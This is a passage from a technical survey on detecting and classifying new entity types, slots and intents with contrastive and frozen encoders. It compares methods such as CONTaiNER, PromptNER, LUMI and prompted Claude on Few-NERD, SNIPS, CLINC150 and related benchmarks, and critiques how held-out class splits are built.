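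Most words have no entity type, so a tagger has to find the entities in a text before it can classify them, and finding them is often harder. Few-NERD, for example, has about 4.6 million words and 492,000 entities, or one entity for every nine words. *PromptNER* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2023) groups its tagger's wrongly labelled phrases by cause, in a test with five new entity types and one or two examples of each. When the new types came from familiar broad categories, 89 per cent of these phrases had wrong boundaries or were not entities, and the other 11 per cent were real entities with the wrong type. A contrastive loss that separates types does little to help a tagger find the right phrases.

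### New types hidden in the "other" label

Ding and colleagues leave Few-NERD's held-out entities in the training sentences but label them O. For example, the passage about the rock album "London" also names the British band Jesus Jones. Few-NERD's harder task, INTRA, tests on places and organisations, so its training data would keep the album label on "London" but label "British" and "Jesus Jones" O.

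If the training data labels band names O (outside any entity), the tagger learns to treat them the same way as words like "the" and "by". If a supervised contrastive loss also counts O as a class, "the" and "by" become positives for "Jesus Jones" and training pulls their embeddings together, which is worse than leaving "Jesus Jones" unlabelled.

Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Novel Slot Detection*, measured the damage. They held out 5 per cent of the slot types in SNIPS and trained a BERT-based tagger on the rest, without a contrastive loss. The tagger then marked a word as new if it lay too far from the centre of every known label. Wu and colleagues compared three ways of treating the held-out phrases in the training text:

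| Held-out phrases in training | F1 on new slots | F1 on known slots |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled O | 1.9 | 94.5 |
| Labelled O, with their words masked | 23.1 | 90.1 |
| Whole sentence removed | 31.7 | 93.1 |

Labelling the new phrases O almost eliminated the tagger's ability to detect them but barely changed its score on known slots. Masking the words recovered most of the loss but not all, perhaps because the tagger still learned from the surrounding words to predict no slot there. Even the best score is somewhat inflated, because Wu and colleagues set the cut-off on validation sentences that contained the same new slots.

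This was a test of rejection, so the tagger got no labelled examples of the new type. A few labelled examples could undo some of the harm, so Few-NERD scores probably suffer less. Wu and colleagues consider removing the sentences the most realistic choice because new slots tend to appear after launch, but this is debatable. The bank's old messages surely contain unlabelled shop names, so if the bank later wants a "shop" slot, its tagger will already have learned to label shops as O.

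The same study also tested similar slot types. F1 on new slots was 15.9 with only "city" held out and 10.8 with only "state" held out, but 27.1 with both held out. Wu and colleagues explain that a tagger trained on states will label a new city as a state, and that this error disappears when it has been trained on neither. Part of the rise may come from having more new phrases to find. Still, the result suggests that similarity to a known type makes a new type harder to detect, even though it may help the tagger learn the type from examples.

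### Learning about slots from intents

Nguyen and colleagues tried to avoid slot labels altogether. Their task, slot induction, is to find where slots begin and end without any labelled slots, and without naming their types. They start from phrases that BERT already treats as units. A probe measures how strongly each word affects BERT's embedding of every other word, and then cuts the sentence into two parts, A and B, at the point that maximises

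F(A, A) + F(B, B) − F(A, B) − F(B, A)

where F(A, B) measures the effect of words in one part on words in the other. The best cut leaves words that affect each other strongly on the same side. The probe then cuts the parts again, to a fixed depth. At a depth of three, "make me a reservation in south carolina" becomes "make", "me", "a reservation in" and "south carolina". A phrase's embedding is the average of its tokens' embeddings.

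Two contrastive losses then adjust BERT. The segment-level loss works within one sentence and is InfoNCE with two candidates. The anchor is the vector of the marker at the start of the sentence, the positive is the set of phrases from the probe, and the negative is a set of phrases cut at random places. The positives are BERT's own guesses about where to cut the sentence, so the loss can reinforce a wrong cut as easily as a right one.

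The sentence-level loss has the same form but uses intent labels. The positive is another sentence with the same intent, and the negative has a different intent. The loss uses similarities between the phrases of the two sentences, after a random fifth of the phrases have been dropped. The reasoning is that sentences with the same intent tend to contain the same slots. For instance, requests to book a restaurant mention a location more often than requests to rate a book do. The full loss is a weighted sum of this loss and the previous one.

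Nguyen and colleagues scored the boundaries by the harmonic mean of two F1 scores, one for keeping the words of a slot together and one for separating them from their neighbours:

| | SNIPS | ATIS |
|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 52.6 | 36.0 |
| With segment-level loss | 53.6 | 38.2 |
| With both losses | 54.7 | 39.1 |
| Tagger trained on slot labels | 83.5 | 73.7 |

The contrastive losses added two to three points, and the gap to a tagger with slot labels stayed around 30 points. These scores are for intents seen in training.

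### How many of the slot types were new?

Nguyen and colleagues tested transfer by splitting the data by intent. They trained an ordinary tagger on the slot labels of the training intents, starting from either the original BERT or the BERT they had adjusted with their two losses, and tested both versions on the remaining intents. They call this a test on "emerging intents and slots".

Although the test intents were all new, some of their slot types also occurred in training. The training intents in SNIPS have 31 slot types and the test intents have 16, for a total of 47. *Coach* (2020), a study of slot filling in new domains, counts only 39 in the whole dataset, so if the two parts cover all 39, 8 types must occur in both. Papers differ slightly on the total for ATIS, with Wu and colleagues counting 79 types and Siddique and colleagues 83.

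| | SNIPS | ATIS |
|---|---|---|
| Types in training intents | 31 | 68 |
| Types in test intents | 16 | 63 |
| Types in the whole dataset | 39 | 79 or 83 |
| Types in both parts | 8 | 52 or 48 |
| Types only in the test intents | 8 | 11 or 15 |
| Slot F1 from original BERT | 15.7 | 65.0 |
| Slot F1 from adjusted BERT | 17.1 | 66.7 |

Half of the SNIPS test types were therefore familiar, and around four-fifths of the ATIS ones.

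The tagger could not have recognised the others, because it learned its labels from the training intents alone. It had no trained output for a type that occurs only in the test intents, so every phrase of such a type counts as missed, however good its embedding. The gains of 1.3 and 1.8 points therefore come from familiar slot types in new intents, such as a city in a new kind of request. In the terms used for intents, this is a known class in a new domain. The researchers could have tested the eight new SNIPS types by freezing each encoder, labelling a few phrases of each type, and classifying the rest by nearest neighbour.

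The difference between the datasets fits this reading. All ATIS requests concern air travel, and cities and dates recur throughout. SNIPS covers unrelated domains, and *A survey of joint intent detection and slot-filling models* (2021) reports that these domains share few slots. Recall on the SNIPS test was below 20 per cent with either encoder.

There is only weak evidence that even the narrower gain comes from contrastive training. Each score is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.7 points, so the gains are probably real. But the adjusted BERT had extra training on the same sentences, and that training used their intent labels. A BERT trained to classify those intents by cross-entropy, or to fill in hidden words in those sentences, might have improved as much.

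Nguyen and colleagues also plot the embeddings of two randomly chosen slot types from the SNIPS test intents. The two types overlap in the original BERT and separate clearly in the adjusted one. The plot at least shows the embeddings directly, without relying on the tagger's fixed list of labels. However, it shows only one of the 120 possible pairs of the 16 types. If every pair was equally likely to be chosen, the chance that both types were new is 8/16 × 7/15, or 23 per cent. A silhouette coefficient over all eight new types would have been much stronger evidence.

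### CONTaiNER and the two Few-NERD tasks

CONTaiNER can recognise new entity types from a few labelled examples. It trains BERT with a contrastive loss on tokens of the known types, then fine-tunes it briefly on the examples of the new types. Each token in a new sentence gets the label of its nearest neighbour among those examples.

During training, each token has a centre and a spread in each of 128 dimensions, and KL divergence measures the distance between two tokens. In one dimension, for two distributions with centres μ₁ and μ₂ and the same spread σ, it is

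KL = (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2σ²)

If the centres are 1 apart, the divergence is 2 when σ is 0.5 but only 0.125 when σ is 2. Two examples of a widely spread type can therefore stay apart while adding little to the loss, whereas a loss on single points keeps pulling them together. The loss is still lowest when the distributions coincide, so this reduces the pressure towards class collapse but doesn't remove it.

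Whether contrastive training helped depended on the choice of distance. The CONTaiNER paper held out six of the 18 types in OntoNotes, a collection of mixed texts, and rotated through three such groups. With five examples per type, the average F1 was 56.2 with distributions, 36.7 with points and Euclidean distance, and 23.3 with points and cosine similarity. CONTaiNER beat the earlier methods in this test by at most 12.75 points, so both point-based versions must have done worse than the best method with no contrastive loss.

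They also compared the embeddings below and above the layer that produces the distributions. With five examples, nearest neighbour scored 51.2 below that layer and 49.8 above it. With one example, the scores were 32.2 and 29.2. These results, from text and held-out types, modestly support the idea that a projection head protects detail in the layer beneath it.

Few-NERD's two few-shot tasks show how the benefit varies with the distance between old and new types. INTRA takes its test types from new broad categories, and the easier task, INTER, takes them from familiar ones. Episodes have five or ten types, with either one to two or five to ten examples of each. The numbers of examples vary because a sentence added for one type often contains others. The table gives F1 averaged over the four combinations, from the comparison by CONTaiNER's developers:

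| | INTRA | INTER |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 29.9 | 49.1 |
| Nearest neighbour | 29.1 | 50.5 |
| Nearest neighbour with likely label order | 31.6 | 53.3 |
| CONTaiNER | 43.9 | 55.8 |

Every method did better on INTER, by 12 points for CONTaiNER and 19 to 22 for the others. Related types make transfer easier. Ding and colleagues found a likely reason when they compared the average embeddings of types in a tagger trained on all 66. Types in the same broad category usually had more similar embeddings than types from different categories.

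The tasks also differ in ways other than relatedness. INTRA has about 100,000 training sentences and INTER 130,000. INTRA also holds out all places and organisations, and places are among the most common entities in the dataset, so more of its test phrases probably appear in the training text labelled O.

CONTaiNER led the best earlier method by 12 points on INTRA and by less than three on INTER, where it was slightly behind with only one or two examples per type. Taken at face value, these results show that contrastive training helps most when the new types are least like the old ones, as the contrastive regulariser seemed to do for intents.

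But CONTaiNER updates its encoder on the new examples, and the methods it beat do not. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of such updating in PromptNER, and with five types and five to ten examples it added 16 points on INTRA and 6 on INTER. In the same setting, CONTaiNER led the prototype method by 12 and 3 points. Much of its advantage on unfamiliar types could therefore come from the extra fine-tuning. CONTaiNER reports that skipping this step on OntoNotes lowered the score by 4.5 points with five examples and 1.1 with one. The step may matter more on Few-NERD's INTRA split, where the new types are further from the training types.

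Related types are also easier to confuse. In an INTER test with five types, Ding and colleagues found that their prototype tagger gave 3.9 per cent of tokens a wrong type from the right broad category, and 5.4 per cent a type from another category. The test types are spread over eight categories, so only a small minority of pairs in such episodes share a category, and each of those pairs must produce far more errors than other pairs do. *A Unified Label-Aware Contrastive Learning Framework for Few-Shot Named Entity Recognition* (2024) plots CONTaiNER's embeddings for six kinds of location and finds considerable overlap. It also reports that CONTaiNER labelled "the Cook Islands Football Association" as an island.

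### When contrast makes overfitting worse

PromptNER works with whole phrases. It puts the names of the wanted types before the sentence, as in "Find some entities, such as none, person, company", and the encoder reads them together. One part of the model proposes phrases, and another compares each phrase's embedding with those of the type names and the labelled examples. Zhang and colleagues fine-tune the model on those examples before testing. PromptNER uses no contrastive loss, yet it averaged 58.3 on INTRA and 67.5 on INTER, 14 and 12 points above CONTaiNER. The exact lead is uncertain because Zhang and colleagues used a newer version of Few-NERD, on which the scores of older methods changed by several points.

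They then added a supervised contrastive loss on phrases, expecting it to help as it had in CONTaiNER:

| | Without contrastive loss | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Few-NERD INTRA | 58.3 | 57.8 |
| Few-NERD INTER | 67.5 | 67.1 |
| New domains, one example | 34.9 | 32.8 |
| New domains, five examples | 46.8 | 46.3 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the loss speeds up overfitting to the new examples. The Few-NERD differences are about as large as the variation between runs. The drop with one example is more convincing, because the score fell on all four datasets. With one example, a phrase's only positive is a copy of itself encoded with different dropout, so the loss gives the model no information about how other members of the type might vary.

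CONTaiNER reports a similar problem. On social-media text with one example per type, fine-tuning scored 18.8 with KL divergence and 27.5 with the plain distance between centres. A single example can't show how widely a type spreads. With five examples, KL divergence scored slightly higher, at 32.5 against 31.1.

The formula in PromptNER may also have contributed to the poor result. As printed, its denominator contains only the negatives, and it uses dot products of vectors whose length is not fixed. InfoNCE approaches zero once the positive scores well above the negatives, so it then has little further effect on training. This version has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing it by lengthening the vectors long after the types are separate. Zhang and colleagues report only final scores and do not compare their loss with SupCon. Their result is therefore a reason for caution about adding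 contrast during few-shot fine-tuning, but weaker evidence against using it beforehand on many known types.

### Using the names of types

Matching texts to class names, as Khalifa and colleagues did with scanned documents, also works for entities. *Label Semantics for Few Shot Named Entity Recognition* (Ma, Ballesteros and colleagues, 2022) uses one BERT encoder for tokens and another for type names. *Mitigating Out-of-Entity Errors in Named Entity Recognition* describes BINDER as using a contrastive loss to compare a description of each type with all the tokens in the text. *A Unified Label-Aware Contrastive Learning Framework for Few-Shot Named Entity Recognition* also contrasts words in context with their labels, and its method beats CONTaiNER on both Few-NERD tasks.

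Slot taggers have used descriptions for longer, mostly without a contrastive loss. *Coach* first identifies the words that belong to any slot, then matches each phrase with the descriptions of the available slots. For each slot, Siddique and colleagues compare every word with the slot's description in context. *Generative Zero-Shot Prompt Learning for Cross-Domain Slot Filling with Inverse Prompting* (2023) describes other methods that turn the slot's name into a question and have a reading-comprehension model find the answer in the request.

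Slot names help, but labelled examples help much more. *Coach* trained on six SNIPS domains and tested on the seventh. Its best version averaged an F1 of 37.4 with descriptions alone, and part of that score came from slots that the domains share. With labelled requests from the new domain, it reached 64.3 with 20 and 75.5 with 50. Some names also carry little information, such as the SNIPS slots "object_name" and "entity_name".

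By the end of 2024, researchers were using large language models for the same task, since these models can read type names as part of an instruction. *BANER* (2024) adapts them to focus on where entities begin and end, which is where PromptNER made most of its errors. It tests them on INTRA and INTER against ten earlier methods, including CONTaiNER. CLLMFS, also from 2024, still uses the contrastive loss, adding it while training a large language model to follow instructions for finding entities.

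## When does a model without task fine-tuning do as well or better?

A frozen encoder is better than a fine-tuned one at rejecting text from another domain. A strong frozen encoder can also group new intents about as well as BERT trained on the target messages. A prompted large language model can handle a new set of intents given only their names. Fine-tuning still helps an encoder reject new classes from a familiar domain, and a fine-tuned encoder answers much faster than a large language model.

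### Rejecting unfamiliar text

Uppaal and colleagues compared frozen RoBERTa with three fine-tuned versions. One used cross-entropy, one used cross-entropy and SupCon together, and one continued pre-training on the known text before using cross-entropy. The table covers three of their tests:

- The known texts are posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions on 20 topics. The new texts are from RTE, a set of sentence pairs for natural language inference.
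- The known texts are film reviews from IMDB. The new ones are shorter extracts from another review collection, SST-2, with the same positive and negative labels.
- The known and new texts are from one news source but have different categories.

The scores are FPR95, the percentage of new texts that the model classifies as known. They use the Mahalanobis distance for the first two tests and nearest neighbour for the third, which suits the frozen encoder.

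| | RTE | Film extracts | New news categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.0 | 0.4 | 84.5 |
| Cross-entropy | 28.5 | 61.8 | 48.9 |
| More pre-training, then cross-entropy | 35.2 | 68.3 | 51.3 |
| Cross-entropy and SupCon | 24.8 | 80.0 | 46.5 |

The frozen encoder rejected every RTE text, while the best fine-tuned version accepted a quarter of them. With new news categories the order reverses.

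The geometry of the embeddings explains both results. Before fine-tuning, the centres of the 20 newsgroup topics were on average only 1.5 degrees apart, and a typical post was 4.3 degrees from its topic's centre. The domain formed one tight cluster, with the RTE texts outside it. After one round of cross-entropy training, the topic centres were about 90 degrees apart and posts were around 20 degrees from them. Texts from outside the domain then fell in the gaps between topics. Because the known posts were more scattered, the cut-off also had to be looser to accept 95 per cent of them.

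In the news data, the new categories were in the same cluster as the known ones before fine-tuning. Uppaal and colleagues measured how much further new texts were than known texts from the nearest centre of a known category. The difference was only 0.14 degrees in the frozen encoder, so no distance cut-off could have separated them well. One round of training raised it to 12 degrees with cross-entropy and 7.5 with SupCon. A frozen encoder might therefore reject a football report that a customer pasted into the bank's chat, but accept a message about a found card as a known request.

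The perfect score on RTE probably overstates how well the frozen encoder recognises subject matter. The encoder also rejected every text from five of the six other datasets tested against 20 Newsgroups, and accepted only 1 to 2 per cent of the film reviews in the sixth, IMDB. Those reviews are long, like many newsgroup posts, while most of the other texts are only a sentence or two, so length and format may have helped the encoder. One of the five datasets was CLINC150's out-of-scope queries, which are much easier to tell from newsgroup posts than from requests that an assistant supports.

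The film test has a different problem, because its classes are not new. If the bank buys a rival whose customers write differently, it will want to accept their messages about lost cards. Accepting 80 per cent of texts from the new source could then be better than accepting 0.4 per cent, provided the classifier labels them correctly.

A frozen encoder that is good at rejecting text from other domains can still be a poor classifier. On 20 Newsgroups, a linear classifier on an encoder given only further pre-training reached about 61 per cent accuracy after 100 rounds, while fine-tuning the whole model reached 86 per cent after ten. A developer who needs both rejection and classification could run two encoders, using the frozen one to reject text from other domains and the fine-tuned one for everything else.

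### Did the contrastive loss matter?

The main results for new news categories have identical rows for cross-entropy and SupCon, so they cannot be used to compare the two. In the round-by-round results, the final AUROC is 0.924 for cross-entropy and 0.925 for SupCon, which is effectively a tie.

One reason may be that Uppaal and colleagues trained on only four texts at a time. With 20 equally common classes and random batches, about 86 per cent of anchors would have no other text of the same class in their batch, so SupCon would have few same-class pairs to learn from. With two classes, only one anchor in eight would lack a partner. On the film reviews, which have two classes, the losses did differ, and the model trained with SupCon accepted 18 points more of the new texts than the one trained with cross-entropy alone.

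The ranking of the three fine-tuning methods on RTE is also uncertain. In a separate comparison of temperatures, SupCon at what appears to be the same setting accepted 34.9 per cent of the new texts instead of 24.8. That difference is as large as the gap between the best and worst fine-tuned versions, but all of them remain far behind the frozen encoder.

### How rejection changes during fine-tuning

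Uppaal and colleagues recommend stopping early, because rejection of text from other domains gets worse as training continues. How much this helps depends on the test. These are the results for the version with SupCon:

| | Frozen | Round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE texts accepted | 0.0 | 18.0 | 24.8 |
| Accuracy on newsgroup topics | – | 76.3 | 86.2 |
| Film extracts accepted | 0.4 | 38.1 | 80.0 |
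| Accuracy on film reviews | – | 92.8 | 93.8 |

On newsgroups, most of the damage happened in the first round. Stopping after that round would lower false acceptance by seven points, but it would also lower accuracy on known topics by ten points. On film reviews, stopping after one round would lower accuracy by only one point and more than halve the share of new extracts accepted.

The film encoder also came close to class collapse. By the tenth round, its two class centres were 168 degrees apart, near the maximum of 180, and reviews were on average 4 degrees from their centre. The encoder trained with cross-entropy alone had centres 130 degrees apart and reviews 14 degrees from their centre, and it rejected the new extracts better.

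For unseen news categories, the AUROC rose from 0.816 to about 0.92 in the first round of fine-tuning, peaked at about 0.935 in the third and then fell by about 0.01. Accuracy on the known categories kept rising until nearly the end. A developer who cares about new classes in a familiar domain therefore needs some fine-tuning, but the later rounds mainly help the known classes.

### When the text encoder is a reference point

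An image study from 2026 gives another reason to leave an encoder frozen. Caselli, Mistretta and colleagues (2026), in *SpectralGCD*, sorted photographs into known and new categories using CLIP, a pair of encoders trained contrastively to match images with text. They describe each photograph by its similarity to a long list of terms, such as "warbler" and "woodpecker", and train a classifier on those similarities. Normally they adjust only the last block of the image encoder. In one experiment they also fine-tuned the text encoder:

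| | Known birds | New birds | Known cars | New cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder frozen | 80.4 | 78.5 | 92.6 | 87.4 |
| Text encoder fine-tuned | 81.0 | 75.9 | 91.3 | 86.0 |

Caselli and colleagues explain that frozen text embeddings keep the meaning of each term fixed, and that training both encoders removes this fixed reference. The bird results fit their explanation, since scores fell by 2.6 points on new species but rose slightly on known ones. The car results are weaker evidence, because scores fell almost as much on known car models as on new ones, and the drop on new ones is within the variation between runs. The training data also included unlabelled photographs of the new categories, so these categories were not strictly unseen.

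Their method also trains the image encoder to match the similarities produced by a larger, frozen CLIP model. Without this, accuracy on new categories fell by 9 points for birds and 14 for cars. But most of the benefit seems to come from learning from a better model rather than from staying close to a frozen one. When the frozen model was no larger than the one in training, accuracy was only 2 points higher on new birds than without this training, and 3 points lower on new cars. The comparison is imperfect because the smaller model was also used to choose which terms to keep.

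### What is left to gain after broad contrastive training

Contrastive training on the bank's intents would teach BERT both those intents and how to represent whole texts in general. *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy for self-supervised training* (González-Márquez, Berens and Kobak, 2025) presents a way to measure the two separately.

One study trained MPNet, a model of BERT's size, with InfoNCE and without labels, using two short extracts from the same document as each positive pair. It then classified machine-learning papers by topic, giving each paper the most common label among its ten nearest neighbours. Training on Reddit posts raised accuracy by 14.7 points over frozen MPNet, and training on the papers' own abstracts added 5.3 more. Reddit posts have little in common with research papers, so almost three-quarters of the 20-point gain came from learning to represent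 texts in general.

An encoder that already has this general skill has less to gain. The next table compares MPNet with two encoders trained contrastively on large, varied collections of text pairs. SBERT is MPNet trained further on over a billion pairs, and BGE is a newer encoder of about the same size. The first column gives the average score over 19 tasks. The others give the accuracy of a logistic regression that classifies intents from frozen embeddings. MASSIVE is a dataset of voice assistant requests.

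| | 19 tasks | BANKING77 | MASSIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 38.9 | 57.4 | 55.9 |
| MPNet trained on paper abstracts | 51.8 | 67.7 | 53.9 |
| SBERT | 58.8 | 81.7 | 69.8 |
| BGE | 62.9 | 87.0 | 72.6 |

Training on about 24,000 machine learning abstracts, with no banking queries, raised accuracy on banking intents by ten points. It lowered accuracy on MASSIVE by two points, so it does not help with every set of intents. SBERT and BGE scored far higher on both. González-Márquez and colleagues warn that the training data for broad encoders may include some of the benchmark data, which would inflate the encoders' scores.

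Even after training on each of six collections of papers and internet posts, MPNet still scored lower than SBERT on all six. MPNet averaged 55.8 per cent in the nearest-neighbour test, and SBERT averaged 59.5 without such training. However, SBERT's own training data included some text from the same sources.

Testing a model on text from its training collection can also hide how poorly it does on other tasks. González-Márquez and colleagues trained a table of token vectors from scratch, with no other layers. It came within 3.5 points of the fine-tuned MPNet on the collections it was trained on, but was 13.4 points behind on other tasks.

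Broad contrastive training can also erase the effects of earlier training. In their work on predicting synonyms, Zhang and colleagues compared five versions of each of nine language models. They had deliberately damaged some versions by training them to predict random words in place of synonyms. They then gave every version the same contrastive training on 50,000 triplets, each containing a sentence, one that follows from it and one that contradicts it. Scores for versions of the same model differed by up to 30 points before this training and by less than two afterwards.

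For example, before contrastive training, one version of Qwen 1.7B averaged 41.9 on 15 embedding tasks, including BANKING77, and a damaged version averaged 25.5. After it, they averaged 64.3 and 64.7. The earlier training used only about two million tokens, so it may have been easy to override. Still, a large gain over an encoder with no contrastive training is weak evidence for a method if 50,000 general-purpose triplets would have produced a similar gain.

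Mesgar and colleagues fine-tuned a broad encoder on known intents and tested it on new ones, which neither of these two studies did. Their gain over frozen SimCSE was less than one point with five examples per intent, as we would expect from the two studies' results.

### Grouping intents with a frozen encoder

Frozen encoders also do well at finding new intents. In *LUMI*, Lin, Hasibi and Verberne (2025) ran k-means on embeddings from Instructor, an encoder trained contrastively on many tasks. Given the true number of intents, this scored 65.5 per cent on BANKING77 and 81.7 on CLINC150. MTP-CLNN, which trained BERT on CLINC150 labels and unlabelled BANKING77 messages, had scored 65.9 on BANKING77. USNID had scored 75.9 on CLINC150 without labels. Instructor is larger than BERT, but size does not fully explain its scores, because MiniLM, which is much smaller than BERT, scored 61.3 on BANKING77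 and 73.6 on CLINC150.

A large language model can improve these groups without changing the encoder. In a method called SPILL, it picks out which of a message's neighbours share its intent, and the method averages their embeddings. LUMI works with labels instead:

1. The language model writes a label for each message after seeing similar messages.
2. It looks at the labels of ten neighbours and adds any that also fit the message.
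3. LUMI averages the embeddings of all these labels, then averages the result with the message's own embedding.
4. It mixes each message's embedding with those of other messages, giving more weight to those with more labels in common.

ClusterLLM, by contrast, uses a language model to choose triplets of messages and fine-tunes the encoder on them. All three methods can start from Instructor, so their results show how much fine-tuning adds to a strong encoder. The table gives clustering accuracy. MTOP is another collection of requests to an assistant, in which the number of requests per intent varies widely.

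| | BANKING77 | CLINC150 | MTOP | MASSIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Instructor | 65.5 | 81.7 | 33.5 | 55.9 |
| ClusterLLM, fine-tuned | 71.2 | 83.8 | 35.0 | 60.7 |
| SPILL, frozen | 71.1 | 85.1 | 37.1 | 62.4 |
| LUMI, frozen | 65.7 | 87.3 | 54.0 | 65.3 |

Fine-tuning on the target messages added 2 to 6 points. Without any fine-tuning, SPILL matched that result on BANKING77 and did slightly better on the other datasets. The methods used different language models, GPT-3.5 for ClusterLLM and Gemma 2 for the other two, so small differences in their scores mean little. ClusterLLM also had an advantage because it was given the number of intents while it adjusted the embeddings.

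LUMI did best on three datasets but added almost nothing on BANKING77. Lin and colleagues found that the language model's labels were too broad there, covering an average of 1.7 real intents each, compared with 1.2 on CLINC150. One label, "card top up issue", covered two different top-up intents.

### Prompting a language model with the intent names

A large language model can also classify messages from a list of intents in its prompt. Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, compared Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, with a fine-tuned RoBERTa. They gave Claude the names of the intents but no labelled examples.

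| | RoBERTa | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| ATIS | 95.9 | 84.1 |
| CLINC150, including out-of-scope queries | 89.1 | 88.5 |
| CLINC150, supported queries only | 96.0 | 89.2 |
| Out-of-scope queries rejected | 58.1 | 85.6 |
| 75 CLINC150 intents used to train RoBERTa | 96.8 | 94.3 |
| The other 75 intents | 0.0 | 93.9 |

The last row tests only RoBERTa's classification head, which had no outputs for the new intents. RoBERTa would have scored zero even if its embeddings had separated those intents perfectly, so this result is not evidence against fine-tuning for new classes.

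Rodrigues and Vas did not test a read-out on embeddings for the new intents, but their other results allow a rough estimate of how well a frozen encoder could do. MiniLM with five labelled examples per intent scored 64.2 per cent on the full CLINC150 test. Since 1,000 of the 5,500 test queries are out of scope, its accuracy on the in-scope queries must have been between 56 and 78 per cent. Choosing among 75 intents would be easier than choosing among 150, so a read-out on embeddings would score far above zero, though probably below Claude unless the encoder was stronger than MiniLM. Claude may also have benefited from its training text, since CLINC150 has been public since 2019.

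On ATIS, even a simple classifier based on word counts reached 95.2 per cent, 11 points above prompted Claude. This is partly because some ATIS intents are unusual combinations, such as "flight+airfare", and Claude often gave a plausible combination that was not on the list. A classifier can learn such conventions from labelled examples, but Claude may not be able to infer them from the intent names alone.

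The out-of-scope results are less one-sided than they look. The reported F1 scores imply that about 98 per cent of RoBERTa's rejections were correct, compared with 84 per cent of Claude's. RoBERTa wrongly rejected only about 10 of the 4,500 supported queries, and Claude about 160. RoBERTa was therefore much less likely to reject a query. Its score would have been higher with a cut-off that allowed as many wrong rejections as Claude made, but Rodrigues and Vas did not test one. They also did not try rejecting queries by their distance from known examples, which Uppaal and colleagues found consistently better than using the head's outputs.

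### Speed and cost

RoBERTa took 2.4 milliseconds to classify a typical query, and Claude took 981, about 400 times as long. One in 20 calls to Claude took longer than 1.8 seconds. Rodrigues and Vas treat half a second as the limit for natural conversation, so Claude would be too slow for a voice assistant but might suit written messages.

Claude cost 25 cents per 1,000 queries. The comparison counts RoBERTa's running cost as zero, which leaves out hardware, labelling and retraining. For a bank whose intents change often, labelling and retraining could easily cost more than the calls to Claude.

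The bank could also use an encoder for familiar messages and send only the doubtful ones to a language model. This works only if the encoder detects which messages are unfamiliar. Found-card messages come from the same domain as the known intents, and even the fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa accepted about half of such new items as known. Many found-card messages might therefore never reach the language model.

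If the assistant sends every message to a language model anyway, it can classify messages from the features that the model computes while processing them. *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (Chen, Yang and Hayou, 2026) tested two ways of doing this on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The training-free method compares the average and spread of a message's features with those of each class, and the other method trains a small classifier on the features. Both did very well at telling mathematics, code and ordinary text apart. The trained classifier was better at finer distinctions, such as Java versus Python, while the training-free method generally did better on mixed or misleading prompts. The study does not test unseen classes, because every class had examples in advance, but a developer using the training-free method could add a class by computing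 its averages from a few examples, without training.

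## When does a held-out class split mislead?

A class can still be familiar to the encoder after its examples are removed from the fine-tuning data. The same kind of message may remain under another label, or the encoder may have trained on the whole dataset beforehand. Even when the classes are new, the result depends on which classes the tester held out, how many there were and whether their labels were correct. These problems can make the measured gain from fine-tuning too large or too small.

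### Known classes under other names

A tagger that has learned to find companies can already do most of what a held-out type called "corporation" requires. *FAMILIARITY* (Golde, Haller and colleagues, 2024) measured how common such overlaps are in zero-shot entity recognition, where the tagger gets no labelled examples of the test types.

Many of these taggers now train on synthetic datasets, in which a language model or a knowledge base supplies the labels. One, NuNER, has about 192,000 entity types. Golde and colleagues compared five synthetic datasets with seven benchmarks on subjects such as films, restaurants and politics. Three of the five contained more than 80 per cent of the benchmark types. When they trained the same tagger on each dataset, it generally did better on types that appeared in its training data. Its F1 on those types rose by 4 to 8 points for every tenfold increase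 in the number of mentions.

Matching names exactly would miss "company" and "corporation", so Golde and colleagues designed a score, also called Familiarity, that counts near-synonyms. For a test type z, the calculation has four steps:

1. Embed the names of z and of every training type with a sentence encoder. Take the cosine similarity of z to each training type, and replace negative values with zero.
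2. Repeat each similarity once for every mention of that training type.
3. Sort the values from highest to lowest and keep the first K. Golde and colleagues set K to 1,000.
4. Average them, giving the value sₖ in place k a weight of 1/k:

Familiarity(z) = Σₖ (sₖ / k) / Σₖ (1 / k)

Suppose the bank holds out the type "shop". Its training data mentions "retailer" (similarity 0.9) twice and "city" (similarity 0.3) many times. With K set to 4, the top similarities are 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. Divided by their ranks, they add up to 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.1 + 0.075 = 1.525. Dividing that by the sum of the weights, 2.083, gives a familiarity of 0.73. With four mentions of "retailer" it would be 0.9, and with none it would be 0.3. With K at 1,000, the first 30 places have just over half the total weight, so a few dozen mentions of a synonym are enough for a high score.

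The table gives the average familiarity of the benchmark types and the tagger's average F1 on them:

| Training dataset | Familiarity | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| NERetrieve | 0.563 | 28.7 |
| LitSet | 0.695 | 38.0 |
| PileNER | 0.887 | 56.8 |
| NuNER | 0.893 | 55.1 |
| AskNews | 0.899 | 58.5 |

The pattern is striking, but these datasets also differ in size and label quality. Within each dataset, the correlation between a type's familiarity and its F1 was only 0.30 to 0.52, so familiarity accounts for roughly 9 to 27 per cent of the variation in F1 between types.

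A better test used subsets of a single dataset. Golde and colleagues trained the tagger on NuNER types that were close to the benchmark types, at an intermediate distance, or far from them. F1 was 45.8, 33.6 and 28.0 respectively. The choice of training types accounts for all or nearly all of this 18-point range, which exceeds CONTaiNER's largest lead over earlier few-shot methods. The same procedure on PileNER gave 45.8, 30.8 and 33.3, so the intermediate types were the worst to train on there, not the most distant ones.

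Familiarity is a limited check on a split because it compares class names, and two datasets can use the same name for different things or different names for the same thing. The score also depends on which encoder embeds the names. NERetrieve scores 0.563 with the recommended sentence encoder and 0.823 with plain BERT, so a cut-off such as 0.7 is meaningful only if the encoder is specified.

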